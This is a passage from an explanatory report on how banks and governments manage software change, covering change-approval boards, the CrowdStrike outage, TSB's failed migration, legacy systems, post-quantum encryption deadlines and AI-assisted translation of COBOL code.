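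The FCA found that firms whose change governance had been in place for over a year had fewer incidents per change than firms with newer arrangements. It takes this as evidence that robust governance reduces failures. That may be right, but firms often reorganise their governance after something has gone badly wrong, so earlier problems could have led to the new arrangements rather than resulted from them. It is hard to tell with only 23 firms. The same caution applies to the other traits of the better firms, which included smaller and more frequent releases, continuous attention to risk and a larger share of the IT budget spent on change.

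The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that change advisory boards (CABs) approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and that at some firms the CAB did not reject a single change all year. It concluded that many CABs may be performing "flight control" (keeping changes from colliding) rather than assurance. An earlier pilot with four firms had also found CABs less effective than they could be.

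This is plausible given the number of changes to review. If the 68,000 major changes came from the 23 firms in the main sample, the average firm made almost 3,000 a year, or 57 a week. A single board meeting for two hours a week would have about two minutes for each change. Large firms presumably have several boards, but even ten or twenty minutes is little time to find a mistake that the author, the reviewer and the tests have all missed.

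### Slower, but no safer?

*Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, makes a much harsher case against outside approval, drawing on the early surveys of the DORA research programme. Its central passage on the subject, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, reports that approval by an external body correlated with longer lead times (here, the time from committing code to running it in production), less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the change failure rate. The book concludes that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

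The evidence came from more than 23,000 questionnaire responses, which the researchers collected between 2014 and 2017 from people at over 2,000 organisations. Respondents reported whether their team needed outside approval for all production changes, needed approval only for high-risk changes, relied on peer review, or had no approval process. They also estimated how fast they delivered software and what share of their changes degraded the service or needed a fix. The researchers then looked for correlations between the answers. Teams that relied on peer review or had no process delivered better, and teams that needed outside approval for everything delivered worse. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes made no clear difference, a result that people who cite the book against CABs tend to omit.

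Outside approval almost certainly slows delivery. A team that finishes a change the day after a fortnightly meeting waits 13 days for the next one. According to a manager quoted by Team Topologies, an engineer at Morgan Stanley who tracked a one-line change counted 81 steps just to create the paperwork and get it approved.

The claim that approval brings no gain in safety is weaker. The surveys sorted failure rates into broad bands, the lowest from 0 to 15 percent. Both the average rate in the FCA's sample and the rate for major changes would fall in that band. A CAB could halve a bank's failure rate for major changes, from 3.8 percent to 1.9 percent, without changing the bank's answer on the questionnaire. (The surveys define failure more broadly than the FCA does, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the bands are very wide.) The lack of correlation is good evidence that outside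 approval does not greatly help teams whose changes fail a third of the time. It says little about whether approval helps organisations that already do fairly well, as most banks seem to.

The answers are also people's impressions of their own teams. Toby Weston of Deutsche Bank, which ran the survey internally, warns in the same article that experienced teams might rate themselves more harshly and weaker ones overrate themselves. Causation could also run the other way, since a company that has had several bad outages is more likely to impose a CAB. And a team with no approval process is more likely to be running a photo-sharing app than a payments ledger, so the "worse than no process" finding may partly reflect differences in the kind of software.

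The DORA research programme still holds much the same position. In guidance based on its 2019 report, it states that it found no evidence that formal outside review is associated with lower failure rates. Nathen Harvey, who leads the programme at Google, adds in the Team Topologies article that organisations with such review were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers". This figure is weaker evidence against review than it sounds, because slow delivery is part of what makes an organisation a low performer. Waiting for a board therefore counts against an organisation even if the board catches mistakes.

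The DORA research programme now goes further than *Accelerate* did. Like Monzo, it argues that heavy approval leads to larger batches and so to more failures, and it reports that its data support this. Some of the effect may come from counting failures per release. Suppose a team makes ten changes, each with a 2 percent chance of being faulty. If it releases them one at a time, 2 percent of its releases fail on average. If it releases them together after a board meeting, that release has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one fault (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The failure rate per release is then about nine times as high, even though the expected number of faults is the same.

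Batches also do harm in other ways. When ten changes go live together and something breaks, engineers have to work out which of the ten caused it, and a rollback removes nine good changes along with the bad one. Changes can also interfere with each other, and ten changes form 45 pairs that might conflict. The FCA's figures, which come from firms' records rather than opinions, support the programme on this point, since firms with smaller and more frequent releases had fewer failures. The figures don't support its recommendation of *DevOps*, in which the same team writes and operates the software. Firms that did more of their development this way had a slightly higher failure rate, though the FCA thought the sample too small for a firm conclusion.

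The programme recommends that a colleague review and approve each change during development, with automated tests to catch what the colleague misses, and that this review be fast enough to use in emergencies too. CABs would stop examining individual changes and instead coordinate teams, improve the process and decide on trade-offs that affect the whole business, such as whether to launch early and accept more risk.

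The research firm Forrester reaches a similar position but is more sympathetic to the old process. Its report *The New Change Management* found no link between sending every change to a CAB and better availability, business results or failure rates. But organisations with effective change management had much better availability, one of the strongest correlations in the research. The second result is a little suspect, because a company with few outages will naturally think it manages change effectively. Forrester also corrects a common misreading of *Accelerate*, which compared central approval with approval inside the team and never tested whether an organisation should have a change process at all.

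### What a 90 percent approval rate can show

A board that approves nearly every change can still be useful, because most changes are fine. If 4 percent of proposed major changes would cause an incident, a perfect board would reject only those and approve the other 96 percent. The FCA's 90 percent approval figure therefore doesn't show that CABs are useless, though critics often cite it as if it did.

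If CABs reviewed every major change and approved exactly 90 percent, the 68,000 changes in the FCA's data that went live would have come from about 75,600 proposals, and the boards would have rejected about 7,600. The benefit of those rejections depends on how many of the rejected changes would have failed, which nobody knows. If the boards also met every two weeks, the average change would have waited one week for a decision.

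| Rejected changes that would have failed | Incidents prevented | Harmless changes rejected | Weeks of waiting per incident prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8%, as with approved changes | 289 | 7,267 | 261 |
| 20% | 1,511 | 6,045 | 50 |
| 50% | 3,778 | 3,778 | 20 |
| 100% | 7,556 | 0 | 10 |

The first row assumes the boards have no skill. Rejecting a tenth of all major changes at random would have prevented the same 290 or so incidents. The last row assumes they never reject a good change, which no committee could manage. The middle of the table is more plausible. If one rejected change in five would have failed, the boards caught 1,511 of the 4,111 faulty proposals, more than a third, while approving nine out of ten major changes.

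The true numbers could be much lower. "Over 90 percent" might mean 98 percent, in which case the boards rejected only about 1,400 changes and, if they chose no better than chance, prevented about 50 incidents. Boards also reject changes for reasons unrelated to faults, such as a clash of dates or a missing signature, so the rejected changes might even have been safer than the approved ones. But many authors repair a rejected change and submit it again. When that happens, the board has delayed the change but improved it, and few of the "harmless changes rejected" are permanently lost.

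The boards that rejected nothing are much harder to defend as filters for bad changes. A firm with the sample's average number of major changes and average failure rate would have had about 113 failed changes in the year, and a board that reviewed and approved every change would have let all of them through.

Change review might still deter bad changes. An engineer who knows that the board will ask for a rollback plan writes one beforehand, and may discover while writing it that no rollback is possible. Another drops a risky shortcut rather than defend it in front of the head of operations. The board's approval rate doesn't count these abandoned changes, and a board that deters very well might have nothing left to reject. Its records would then look identical to those of a useless board. Review also deters good changes. An engineer who dreads 81 steps of paperwork may leave a small security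 weakness unfixed.

Comparing the failure rates of reviewed and unreviewed changes does not show whether review works either, because organisations send changes to the board when they consider them risky. Major changes get the most review and fail more than twice as often as changes in general, but this does not show that review makes them fail. The useful comparison is between similar changes with and without a board, and neither the FCA nor the surveys made it.

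A bank could run that experiment by randomly assigning half of its major changes to a CAB and the other half to a reviewer inside the team. But to reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, it would need about 5,000 changes in each group, more than three years' worth for an average firm in the FCA's sample. A single firm can therefore run a board for years without learning whether it works, which may be why experienced people disagree stubbornly about CABs.

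On the available evidence, requiring outside approval for every change does not seem worth the delay. It slows all changes, most of which could not have done much damage, and neither the DORA research programme nor Forrester found that it was associated with fewer failures. For major changes, the question is open. A board that knows the systems, has time to read the proposals and sometimes refuses them could plausibly justify the delay, but the FCA's figures do not show whether such boards are common or rare.

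For a programmer, or an AI model that writes code, the difference matters less than one might expect. Better code should cause fewer incidents with or without a review board. But a board that spends two minutes on each ticket sees the description, the test results and the rollback plan, so it can hardly tell excellent code from code that is merely well documented.

### Updates that customers do not review

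An organisation can review a change only if it knows the change is coming, and with suppliers' software it often does not. Outside suppliers did over 30 percent of the development work at the firms the FCA studied, and they often failed to announce their changes. Most of the firms did not track these changes effectively. Of all the incidents that financial firms reported to the FCA in 2019, 18 percent arose at third parties. Changes caused 22 percent of these third-party incidents, or about 4 percent of all reported incidents.

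On 19 July 2024, a change by a single supplier caused one of the largest computer outages in history. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of an attack. It does this from the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. Just after 04:00 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out a small file describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour for Falcon to detect. The file made Falcon look for 21 pieces of input when the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing one from memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed.

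CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had by then crashed 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of them were at airlines, banks and hospitals. Withdrawing the file did little for computers that had already crashed, because many could not stay running long enough to receive the correction. Staff had to restart those one by one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

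Many of the victims had careful change control. Falcon even had a setting that let customers stay one or two versions behind the latest release, so that others would run into any problems first. But the setting applied only to new versions of the program itself. CrowdStrike treated the files describing suspicious behaviour as data and sent them to everyone at once. Customers who had deliberately chosen an older version therefore still received the faulty file, and no customer's CAB had a chance to review it.

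A change review board probably would not have stopped CrowdStrike's faulty update. A ticket reading "routine update to threat detection" would have given the board no reason to object, and CrowdStrike's automated checker, which was itself faulty, had passed the file. Installing the file on one ordinary Windows computer running the affected version of Falcon would have exposed the problem, because the computer would have crashed almost immediately. A staged release would also have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of the machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

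Some rules try to cover suppliers' software. The European Union's rules for financial firms call for testing before deployment, including of suppliers' source code "where feasible", a large exception when the supplier keeps its code secret. Before installing software on important grid systems, a company under NERC's standard must verify who the supplier is and that nobody has tampered with the software, if the supplier provides a way to do so. The CrowdStrike file would have passed both checks, because it came from CrowdStrike and arrived unaltered. In August 2025 NIST (2025) revised the federal catalogue to make software updates and patches more secure and reliable.

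CrowdStrike promised to release such files in stages and to let customers control when they receive them. That returns the decision to the customer's own change process, with the usual delay. A bank that holds back each file for a day has time to learn whether it crashes computers, but during that day the bank can't recognise the newest attacks.

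## Why do decades-old systems survive?

Britain's main database of criminal records, the Police National Computer, dates from 1974, and all front-line police forces still used it in March 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023). Replacing such a system takes a long time because programmers have to work out everything it does and move whatever depends on it. An old programming language adds to the difficulty, but a good programmer can learn one much faster than that.

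### What a replacement has to reproduce

Suppose the bank decides to replace its forty-year-old COBOL ledger. The developers ask for a description of what the ledger does and find that the only complete one is the code. In 1991, say, the bank bought a smaller lender and promised that lender's customers they would never pay a certain fee, so a programmer added three lines to exempt them. The manager who made the promise has retired, and nobody can find the letter that recorded it. A developer can see from the code that some accounts are exempt, but a lawyer would have to determine whether the bank still owes them the exemption.

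The data can be just as obscure. Programmers once saved expensive storage by shortening years to two digits, and clerks who had no field for recording a customer's death might have typed 99 as the branch number. If 0.1 percent of ten million accounts contain workarounds like these, a conversion program could get 10,000 accounts wrong.

Other programs also rely on the ledger. Over forty years, the fraud, tax and mortgage teams have each written software that reads its files, often without telling anyone. The bank may learn of a link only when a file fails to arrive. Such one-off links are also common in British public bodies, according to the *State of digital government review* (2025), a survey-based study by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

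Many old systems do their main work in an overnight *batch run*, which processes the day's transactions in a fixed order. That order can affect the result. For example, if a customer with £50 spends £120 in the morning and receives £100 in the afternoon, a batch run that adds deposits first never takes the account below £30. A modern ledger that handles each payment as it arrives would show the customer £70 overdrawn at lunchtime, and the bank might charge a fee. Before switching, the bank has to decide which result it wants and check every other program that depends on the books closing at midnight.

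No complete test exists for any of this. If a fee depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and nobody wrote down the right answer for each. The usual substitute is to run the old and new ledgers on the same transactions and compare the results. But when they disagree, the old one may be wrong, and the choice is then to keep its error or change the balances of people who have never complained. A three-month comparison may also miss whatever the ledger does only at the end of the tax year.

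The few employees who could settle these questions are usually busy keeping the old ledger running. The bank needs them for both jobs, and it can't stop operating while they answer.

### Why waiting can be rational

DSIT found that old systems often cost three to four times as much to maintain as modern alternatives. But replacing them also costs money, and the project may fail, which weakens the case for replacement.

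Suppose a bank's old ledger system costs £20 million a year to maintain, a modern one would cost £5 million, and the replacement takes five years and £100 million. The bank then saves £15 million a year, so it recovers its money 6.7 years after the switch, or nearly 12 years after the project started. If there is also a one-in-three chance that the project fails and delivers nothing, the expected saving falls to £10 million a year, and the bank breaks even 15 years after the start. Few executives stay in a job that long. Keeping the old system for another year costs £15 million more than running a modern one would, but the bank will almost certainly keep operating.

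A one-in-three chance of failure is not too pessimistic an estimate. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025). It abandoned the first three attempts. In the fourth, it installed a new system at five medical centres, then paused in 2023 because veterans and clinicians were unhappy with it. It has since resumed the work. At the Federal Aviation Administration, replacing an air traffic control system can take more than 12 years on average, even once the agency has a plan.

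The savings can also be slow to appear. In December 2023 GAO looked at 24 projects that a federal modernisation fund had paid for. They were supposed to save about $756 million and had so far saved $14.8 million, or 2 percent. That share should rise, since savings come after the spending, but a finance director would be right to discount the next forecast.

But this calculation leaves out some drawbacks of waiting, including the failed emergency changes that the FCA linked to legacy technology. Each year, more people who understand the ledger retire and other teams build more software on top of it, so replacing it gets harder. Half of the organisations that answered DSIT's question said that money set aside for fixing legacy systems frequently goes to something else. Britain's vehicle licensing agency, for example, had to divert funds to carry out new policy on electric vehicles. A bank can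 defensibly decide to wait 15 times in a row and end up with a ledger that nobody on its staff understands. Waiting would look wiser if AI made it cheap to translate old code, though a translation would not recover the lost letter from 1991.

### What the audits found

For its July 2025 audit, GAO asked 24 large federal agencies to name the three legacy systems they most needed to modernise, and they named 69 in total. GAO gave each system points for 16 attributes, including its age, its running costs, whether suppliers still supported it and how exposed it was to attack. The 11 highest-scoring systems together cost about $754 million a year to run. GAO withheld their names for security reasons.

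| Department or agency | Purpose | Age of system (years) | Oldest hardware | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Defence contracts | 60 | 2 years | No plan |
| Treasury | Tax processing | 59 | 1 year | Partly dated |
| Health and Human Services | Patient care and administration | 55 | 1 year | 2035 |
| Treasury | Tax processing | 51 | 6 months | Partly dated |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Radiation monitoring | 51 | 16 years | 2028 |
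| Agriculture | Personnel and payroll | 41 | None of its own | 2031 |
| Transportation | Aeronautical information | 31 | 16 years | 2030 |
| Commerce | Financial management | 30 | Unknown | Partly dated |
| Homeland Security | Biometric information | 30 | 13 years | 2026 |
| Energy | Human resources | 25 | 3 years | No plan |
| Interior | Dams and power plants | 23 | 23 years | 2027 |

Eight of the 11 systems use outdated languages such as COBOL, but four of the five oldest run on hardware no more than two years old. The agencies have evidently been willing to buy new machines, and have moved the old software onto them. A sixty-year-old system is therefore not necessarily neglected, but agencies keep putting off replacing its software, which contains the rules.

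The ranking is limited because each agency could name only three systems, however many bad ones it had, and because a system scored points for age even if it worked well. The total number of legacy systems is unknown but much larger than 69, since the Internal Revenue Service alone had identified 231 by April 2020.

U.S. agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on IT, and they typically report that about 80 percent of it goes to running and maintaining what they already have. That share includes last year's laptops as well as tax software from the 1960s, and agencies do not have to report the two separately, so it does not show how much legacy systems cost. The 11 worst systems account for less than 1 percent of this upkeep spending. DSIT gives 67 to 70 percent as the usual share for upkeep in heavily regulated private industries, so the U.S. figure is high but not extreme.

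Progress has been slow. In 2019 GAO identified ten systems as the most urgent to replace or modernise, and by February 2025 agencies had finished three, which were 14, 17 and 34 years old in 2019. They had finished none of the four that were 45 or older in 2019. This is consistent with systems getting harder to replace as they age, though ten systems are too few to prove it. Agencies did somewhat better on the wider 2019 list, completing 28 of 65.

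GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring agencies to write modernisation plans, since only three of the 11 systems had complete ones. Congress had not acted by February 2026, according to GAO's public record of the recommendation, which does not track the individual systems. Homeland Security's planned date for its biometric system, September 2026, has passed.

DSIT estimates that 28 percent of central government systems in Britain were legacy in 2024, up from 26 percent in 2023. It classes a system as legacy because of problems such as lost supplier support or being impossible to update, not because of age. The estimate is rough, since answers from central government organisations ranged from 10 to 60 percent and about 15 percent of all respondents could not give a figure, so the two-point rise may not reflect a real change. According to TechRadar, a later report by the think tank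 Re:State found that nearly a quarter of 319 assessed central government systems were in the highest risk class. The UK government planned to start gathering fuller data in autumn 2026.

Seven of the 11 American systems have known security flaws that the agencies cannot fix without modernising the systems. An agency's developers may have to wait until 2030 for a system they can safely change. Until then, an intruder who can reach the old system can try to exploit its flaws. Some agencies are trying to reduce the danger in other ways, and one has disconnected outdated components from its network and the internet.

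### TSB's weekend in April

Failures like TSB's 2018 migration make other banks keep their old systems, although the platform TSB left was in good condition. The British bank had split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still rented Lloyds' systems, and could have done so until 2024. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, calls those systems "stable, resilient and scalable". Late in 2014, outside advisers recommended that TSB leave by having another company run a copy of the Lloyds platform. Then the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, expecting to save about £160 million a year by moving it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform, Proteo.

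Sabadell had moved seven other banks to Proteo, but none in Britain, and the British version was new. The planners began with a target date at the end of 2017 and worked backwards from it. They missed that date, drew up another plan and soon fell behind that too. TSB, which had 5.2 million customers, moved most of its corporate systems, customer services and customer data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018.

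The data arrived intact, but customers could not log in to their accounts online or on their phones, and some of those who did get in encountered data breaches. They called the bank instead, overwhelming phone lines that were also faulty. Then they queued at the branches, all 550 of which had problems, including slow computers.

The new platform ran in two data centres at once, so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy use. Weeks before the move, its IT staff accepted a proposal from Sabadell's IT subsidiary to test only one. They considered the risk that a full test would disrupt live services, but not the risk of skipping it. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) concludes that the full test would probably have revealed the configuration fault that kept customers out of internet and mobile banking.

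TSB's change control included a board, an audit committee, a risk department, outside advisers and a 972-page memo on whether to proceed. But the IT staff regarded the reduced test as purely technical and agreed to it informally, so the decision never went to the committee that was supposed to approve it.

TSB also could not go back to its old system. Its contract required it to give up its place on the Lloyds platform in order to leave, and it lost access very soon after the data had moved. Engineers had to repair the new system while customers were using it, and TSB did not return to normal until 10 December, more than seven months later.

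By April 2019 TSB had received 225,492 complaints, equal to about 4.3 percent of its customers, and had paid £32.7 million in redress. The number of people affected was probably much higher, because many would not have complained. The Bank of England announced that the two regulators had fined TSB £48.65 million, after a 30 percent discount for settling. The PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 (*Final Notice*, 2023).

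Redress and fines together come to about £81 million, or half of one year's expected savings. On those figures alone, the migration could still have been a good bet for Sabadell. But they leave out repairs and lost customers, and the people who could not reach their money had no share in the expected gains.

### A replacement with a date

Much of the difficulty in these cases was working out what to build. For the switch to quantum-resistant encryption, that work is mostly done, but installation will still take years. Today's computers rely on *public-key cryptography* to agree on secret keys over an open network and to sign messages and software so that others can check where they came from. This method depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. In 2024 NIST published replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing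 on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

*Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, a White House executive order of 22 June 2026, sets the main American deadlines. Infosecurity Magazine reported that they cover federal agencies' "high value assets" and "high impact systems". A separate rule applies to national security systems.

| Date | What should happen |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
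| End of 2027 | The Commerce Department finishes a pilot migration |
| 31 December 2030 | The most important federal systems use quantum-resistant methods to agree on keys |
| 31 December 2031 | The same systems use quantum-resistant signatures |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the previous federal deadline was 2035. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) describes guidance that NIST issued in October to help agencies decide which systems to switch first. Even on the faster schedule, the government will need more than six years from the published standard to finish switching its most important systems.

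It makes sense to change the keys before the signatures because a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when a large enough quantum computer exists. A message sent in 2026 that must stay secret for 25 years therefore needs protection that will last until 2051. Spies are already recording messages, according to the US National Security Agency, and no later upgrade can protect what they have copied. Forging a signature, however, requires a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery.

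On 2 December, NSA (2026) called for faster action and explained why the work takes so long. An organisation must first find every place where it uses the old methods, including inside suppliers' products. A web server may need only new software and settings. But many devices check signatures with code built into the hardware, which the owner may be unable to change. Others lack the memory or processing power for the new algorithms. A power company that buys a controller with these limits in 2026 and keeps it for 15 years will still be using it in 2041, ten years after the federal deadline for signatures.

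The NSA's immediate reason for urgency was that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. American agencies said these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but still asked industry to upgrade quickly. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, also called for urgent action. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Australian agencies and eight large technology companies had made the same call. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, wanted organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users. TSB's experience suggests that this is sensible, because organisations that hurry to meet a date may skip the test that would have found the fault.

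The replacements may also need replacing. In the same week, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as Otto reported. The method does not break either standard in practice, but the company said it had become "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. Waiting for something better would leave today's messages open to recording, and the old methods are known to be vulnerable to quantum computers. The NSA advises organisations to make sure that their systems can switch algorithms again, with enough spare memory and processing power for whatever comes next. Such systems cost more to buy, and the savings go to whoever has to change them in 2040.

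## Can AI now rewrite old systems or work around them?

By late 2026, AI models could translate nearly all the COBOL programs in a strict test into modern languages without changing what the programs did. But a bank that wants to retire its old ledger must also find out why the code does what it does, move the data, run the old and new systems side by side, and switch its customers over. AI has made some of these stages much cheaper and barely affected others. No bank or government appears to have publicly reported completing a switch of its core system to AI-translated code.

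### Recovering the rules

To learn how the ledger calculates a fee, an engineer has to find the program that charges it, trace each number back to its source file, and look for every other program that uses that file. Anthropic's February 2026 blog post *COBOL Modernization with AI* argues that modernisation stalled for years because understanding old code cost more than rewriting it, and that AI has reversed this. Anthropic's tool Claude Code can analyse the programs, map how they depend on each other and write the missing documentation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics*.

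Reading the code has become cheap, as a rough calculation shows. AI companies charge by the token, a short chunk of text unrelated to the access tokens described earlier. Suppose the ledger has 10 million lines of about ten tokens each, and a model costs $5 per million tokens it reads. Reading the whole ledger once would cost $500, and reading it a hundred times would cost $50,000. An engineer studying 100 lines an hour would need 100,000 hours to read it once, or more than 50 years of full-time work.

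The resulting descriptions are good but incomplete. In *LegacyCodeBench*, a test from January 2026, five models documented 200 real COBOL programs and scored between 86 and 92 percent. Tools built for COBOL did only slightly better than general-purpose models. One of the general-purpose models was GPT-4o, from 2024, so current models would probably score higher.

Rosenbaum argues in *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* that capturing most of the rules is not enough. Rosenbaum is chief technology officer of Swimm, which sells a competing product, but the objection is a good one. If the ledger contains 20,000 rules and a model describes 95 percent of them correctly, 1,000 are wrong or missing and nobody knows which. Someone then has to check all 20,000 or find an easier way to locate the errors.

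Some of the information the bank needs is not in the code. HKU SPACE's *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, which draws on work with more than 400 corporate customers, attributes the success or failure of these projects to the effort to understand the existing system, and says AI needs context that source code alone cannot provide. A model can find the three lines that implement the 1991 fee exemption in minutes, but it cannot find the promise behind the exemption. If 2 percent of the 20,000 rules need a ruling from a lawyer or a product manager, a committee that settles ten a week will take 40 weeks to decide all 400.

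### Translating the code

A translation can keep the original's sections in the same order, and often its cryptic names. Engineers can then compare the two versions piece by piece, but the Java program is almost as hard to change as the COBOL one. A redesign produces cleaner code but is harder to compare with the original.

The best published results on translation come from OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, released on 19 October 2026. The models had to convert COBOL programs into C++, Python, Rust, Java or Kotlin and preserve the programs' behaviour exactly, including how they rounded surplus decimals and handled missing records, according to the French news report *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (24matins, 2026). A migration counted as a success only if it passed every test. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97.9 percent at high reasoning effort,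 where it worked longer on each problem, and 86.6 percent at low effort.

If a bank's ledger had 5,000 programs, each as hard as those in the test, about 105 translations would fail at high effort and 670 at low effort. Engineers could repair 105 programs by hand, and the failures would be easy to find if the bank's tests were as thorough as OpenAI's. A wrong translation that passes an incomplete set of tests is much more dangerous than one that fails.

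OpenAI also had models build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages. GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4 percent of the tests on average, compared with 26.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. COBOL was the hardest language, at 72 percent. Models scored lower on two other tests than on OpenAI's migration test. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tested whether models could reimplement working programs in another language, and Factory's *Legacy-Bench* covered several kinds of work on old code, including fixing bugs.

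| Test | Task | Best score | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, migration | Translate COBOL programs and preserve their behaviour | 97.9% | October 2026 |
| *LegacyCodeBench* | Document COBOL programs | 92% | January 2026 or earlier |
| OpenAI, database engine | Write a new program in COBOL | 72% (GPT-6 Astra) | October 2026 |
| Vals AI | Reimplement working programs in another language | 69.8% | October 2026 |
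| Factory | Work on legacy code, including bug fixes | 42.5% | Older than OpenAI's October models |

The scores are not directly comparable because the programs and the marking differ. Vals AI has since replaced its test with a version that uses revised test suites. Even so, the scores vary too much for any one of them to be a reliable estimate of the share of a real ledger that AI could translate.

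Factory attributes its agents' low scores to how hard some errors are to see. The agents did best at fixing bugs in an old version of Java, because a failing Java program reports what went wrong and where, so the agent can adjust and try again. They did worst at fixing bugs in COBOL, where errors are less visible. If a COBOL program runs to the end and prints the wrong balance, an agent gets no sign of the error unless someone has supplied the right balance.

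### Proving that old and new behave alike

Engineers can get those answers from the old system by running both versions on the same inputs. AI has also made this comparison much less work. A model can read a program, list the conditions that change its result and write tests for each, such as one withdrawal of exactly the overdraft limit and another of a penny more.

Small differences in rounding can be expensive. Suppose an account holds £1,234.56 and earns 0.0137 percent interest a day, which comes to 16.9 pence. COBOL by default cuts off the extra digits and pays 16 pence, while a new program that rounds to the nearest penny pays 17. The two methods would differ by a penny on about half of all accounts. At a bank with ten million accounts, that is about £50,000 a day, or £18 million a year, and an auditor would want the difference explained.

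Successful tests can show that the two versions rarely disagree, but not that they never do. If a million randomly chosen transactions produce no differences, the bank can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below three in a million. At ten million transactions a day, that still allows up to 30 errors. The estimate also assumes that next year's transactions will resemble the ones in the test.

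For small programs, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that two versions always give the same result. A proof for a whole ledger would also have to cover the files it reads, the order of the overnight run and the programs that other departments attached to it, so someone would first have to describe all of these precisely. 24matins cautions that, even with OpenAI's scores, production software still needs expert review and complete tests against the business rules and the system's dependencies.

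### Moving the data and switching over

AI can write the programs that convert old records, and can search those records for oddities. For example, it might flag 4,000 accounts at branch 99 that have had no transactions since the 1990s as possibly belonging to people who have died. The bank would have to check this before writing to the families. The model also needs access to customer records, or to a copy with the names removed, and somebody has to approve that access.

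If the bank wants to compare the two ledgers over three month-ends, it has to run them in parallel for three months. Engineers can speed this up by setting the clock forward on a test copy and simulating a year-end, but only if they know what the year-end inputs look like. AI helps more with sorting the results. Two thousand differences in one night may have only five causes, and a model can group them by cause before staff arrive. Staff then have to decide which ledger is right in each case.

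Switching to the new system requires executives to accept a risk that better code can reduce but not remove. When TSB switched, the data arrived intact, but customers could not log in. A bank can lower the risk by moving its customers in groups, perhaps 1 percent at first, but it then has to run both ledgers for longer and pass payments between them, because customers on one will want to pay customers on the other. AI can write the software that connects the ledgers, but it can't authorise the bank to move the first 100,000 customers.

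### Announcements and finished migrations

The boldest recent plan comes from Cisco, the American maker of network equipment. Royle (2026), in *Cisco chief found a 27-year-old ex-founder ‘buried away in the organization’*, reported on 30 October that the company's president, Jeetu Patel, had given a young engineer unlimited AI tokens to rewrite its old code. The engineer, Padmanabhan Krishnamurthy, had joined in 2025 when Cisco bought a translation start-up he had co-founded. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Cisco Gives Engineer Unlimited AI Tokens To Rewrite Legacy Code* (2026), Krishnamurthy thought a two-person team could do the job and set a four-week deadline to prove it. Cisco ultimately aims to rewrite 98 percent of its legacy code within 24 months, by autumn 2028.

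This is a plan, and a four-week trial can show only that the method works on some of the code. Patel also spoke of "refactoring", which usually means restructuring code without changing what it does and may not involve a new language. If Cisco measures the 98 percent in lines, the remaining 2 percent could contain most of the difficulty. The person who wants the rewrite does have the president's backing, and a lack of such backing stops many of these projects. Cisco's customers would still have to install the new versions in their own networks, on their own schedules.

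PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026) reports that Brazil's largest bank used AI to cut migration time for the batch systems on its mainframe (a large central computer built for huge volumes of transactions) by up to 70 percent, and to deliver projects up to 3.3 times as fast. Those may be the same result, since work that takes 30 percent of the time goes about 3.3 times as fast. The bank checked every rule the AI extracted using a validation framework, and the generated code passed its security and quality checks on the first attempt.

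This is better evidence than a benchmark because it comes from a working bank's own systems. But "up to 70 percent" is the best case, and faster migration of batch systems does not mean the bank has retired its old core.

Mandl and Mandl note that Amazon documents a larger, completed project, which moved about 30,000 applications to Java 17, a newer version of the Java language, with measurable savings in effort and cost. This was much easier than replacing a ledger because the applications stayed in the same language, one company owned them all, and engineers could generally upgrade them one at a time.

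Banks have also replaced whole core systems without this kind of AI. Reuters reported in 2017 that Commonwealth Bank of Australia had done so over five years, at a cost of more than A$1 billion. That fits the estimate in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) that a core replacement usually takes up to five years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

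No AI-assisted core migration has been finished yet, but this is limited evidence against AI because such projects take years. OpenAI published its COBOL results in October 2026. A bank that started migrating that day and worked twice as fast as Commonwealth Bank would not finish until 2029. Claims that AI has solved the legacy problem will remain forecasts until some of these projects end.

### Social Security's sixty million lines

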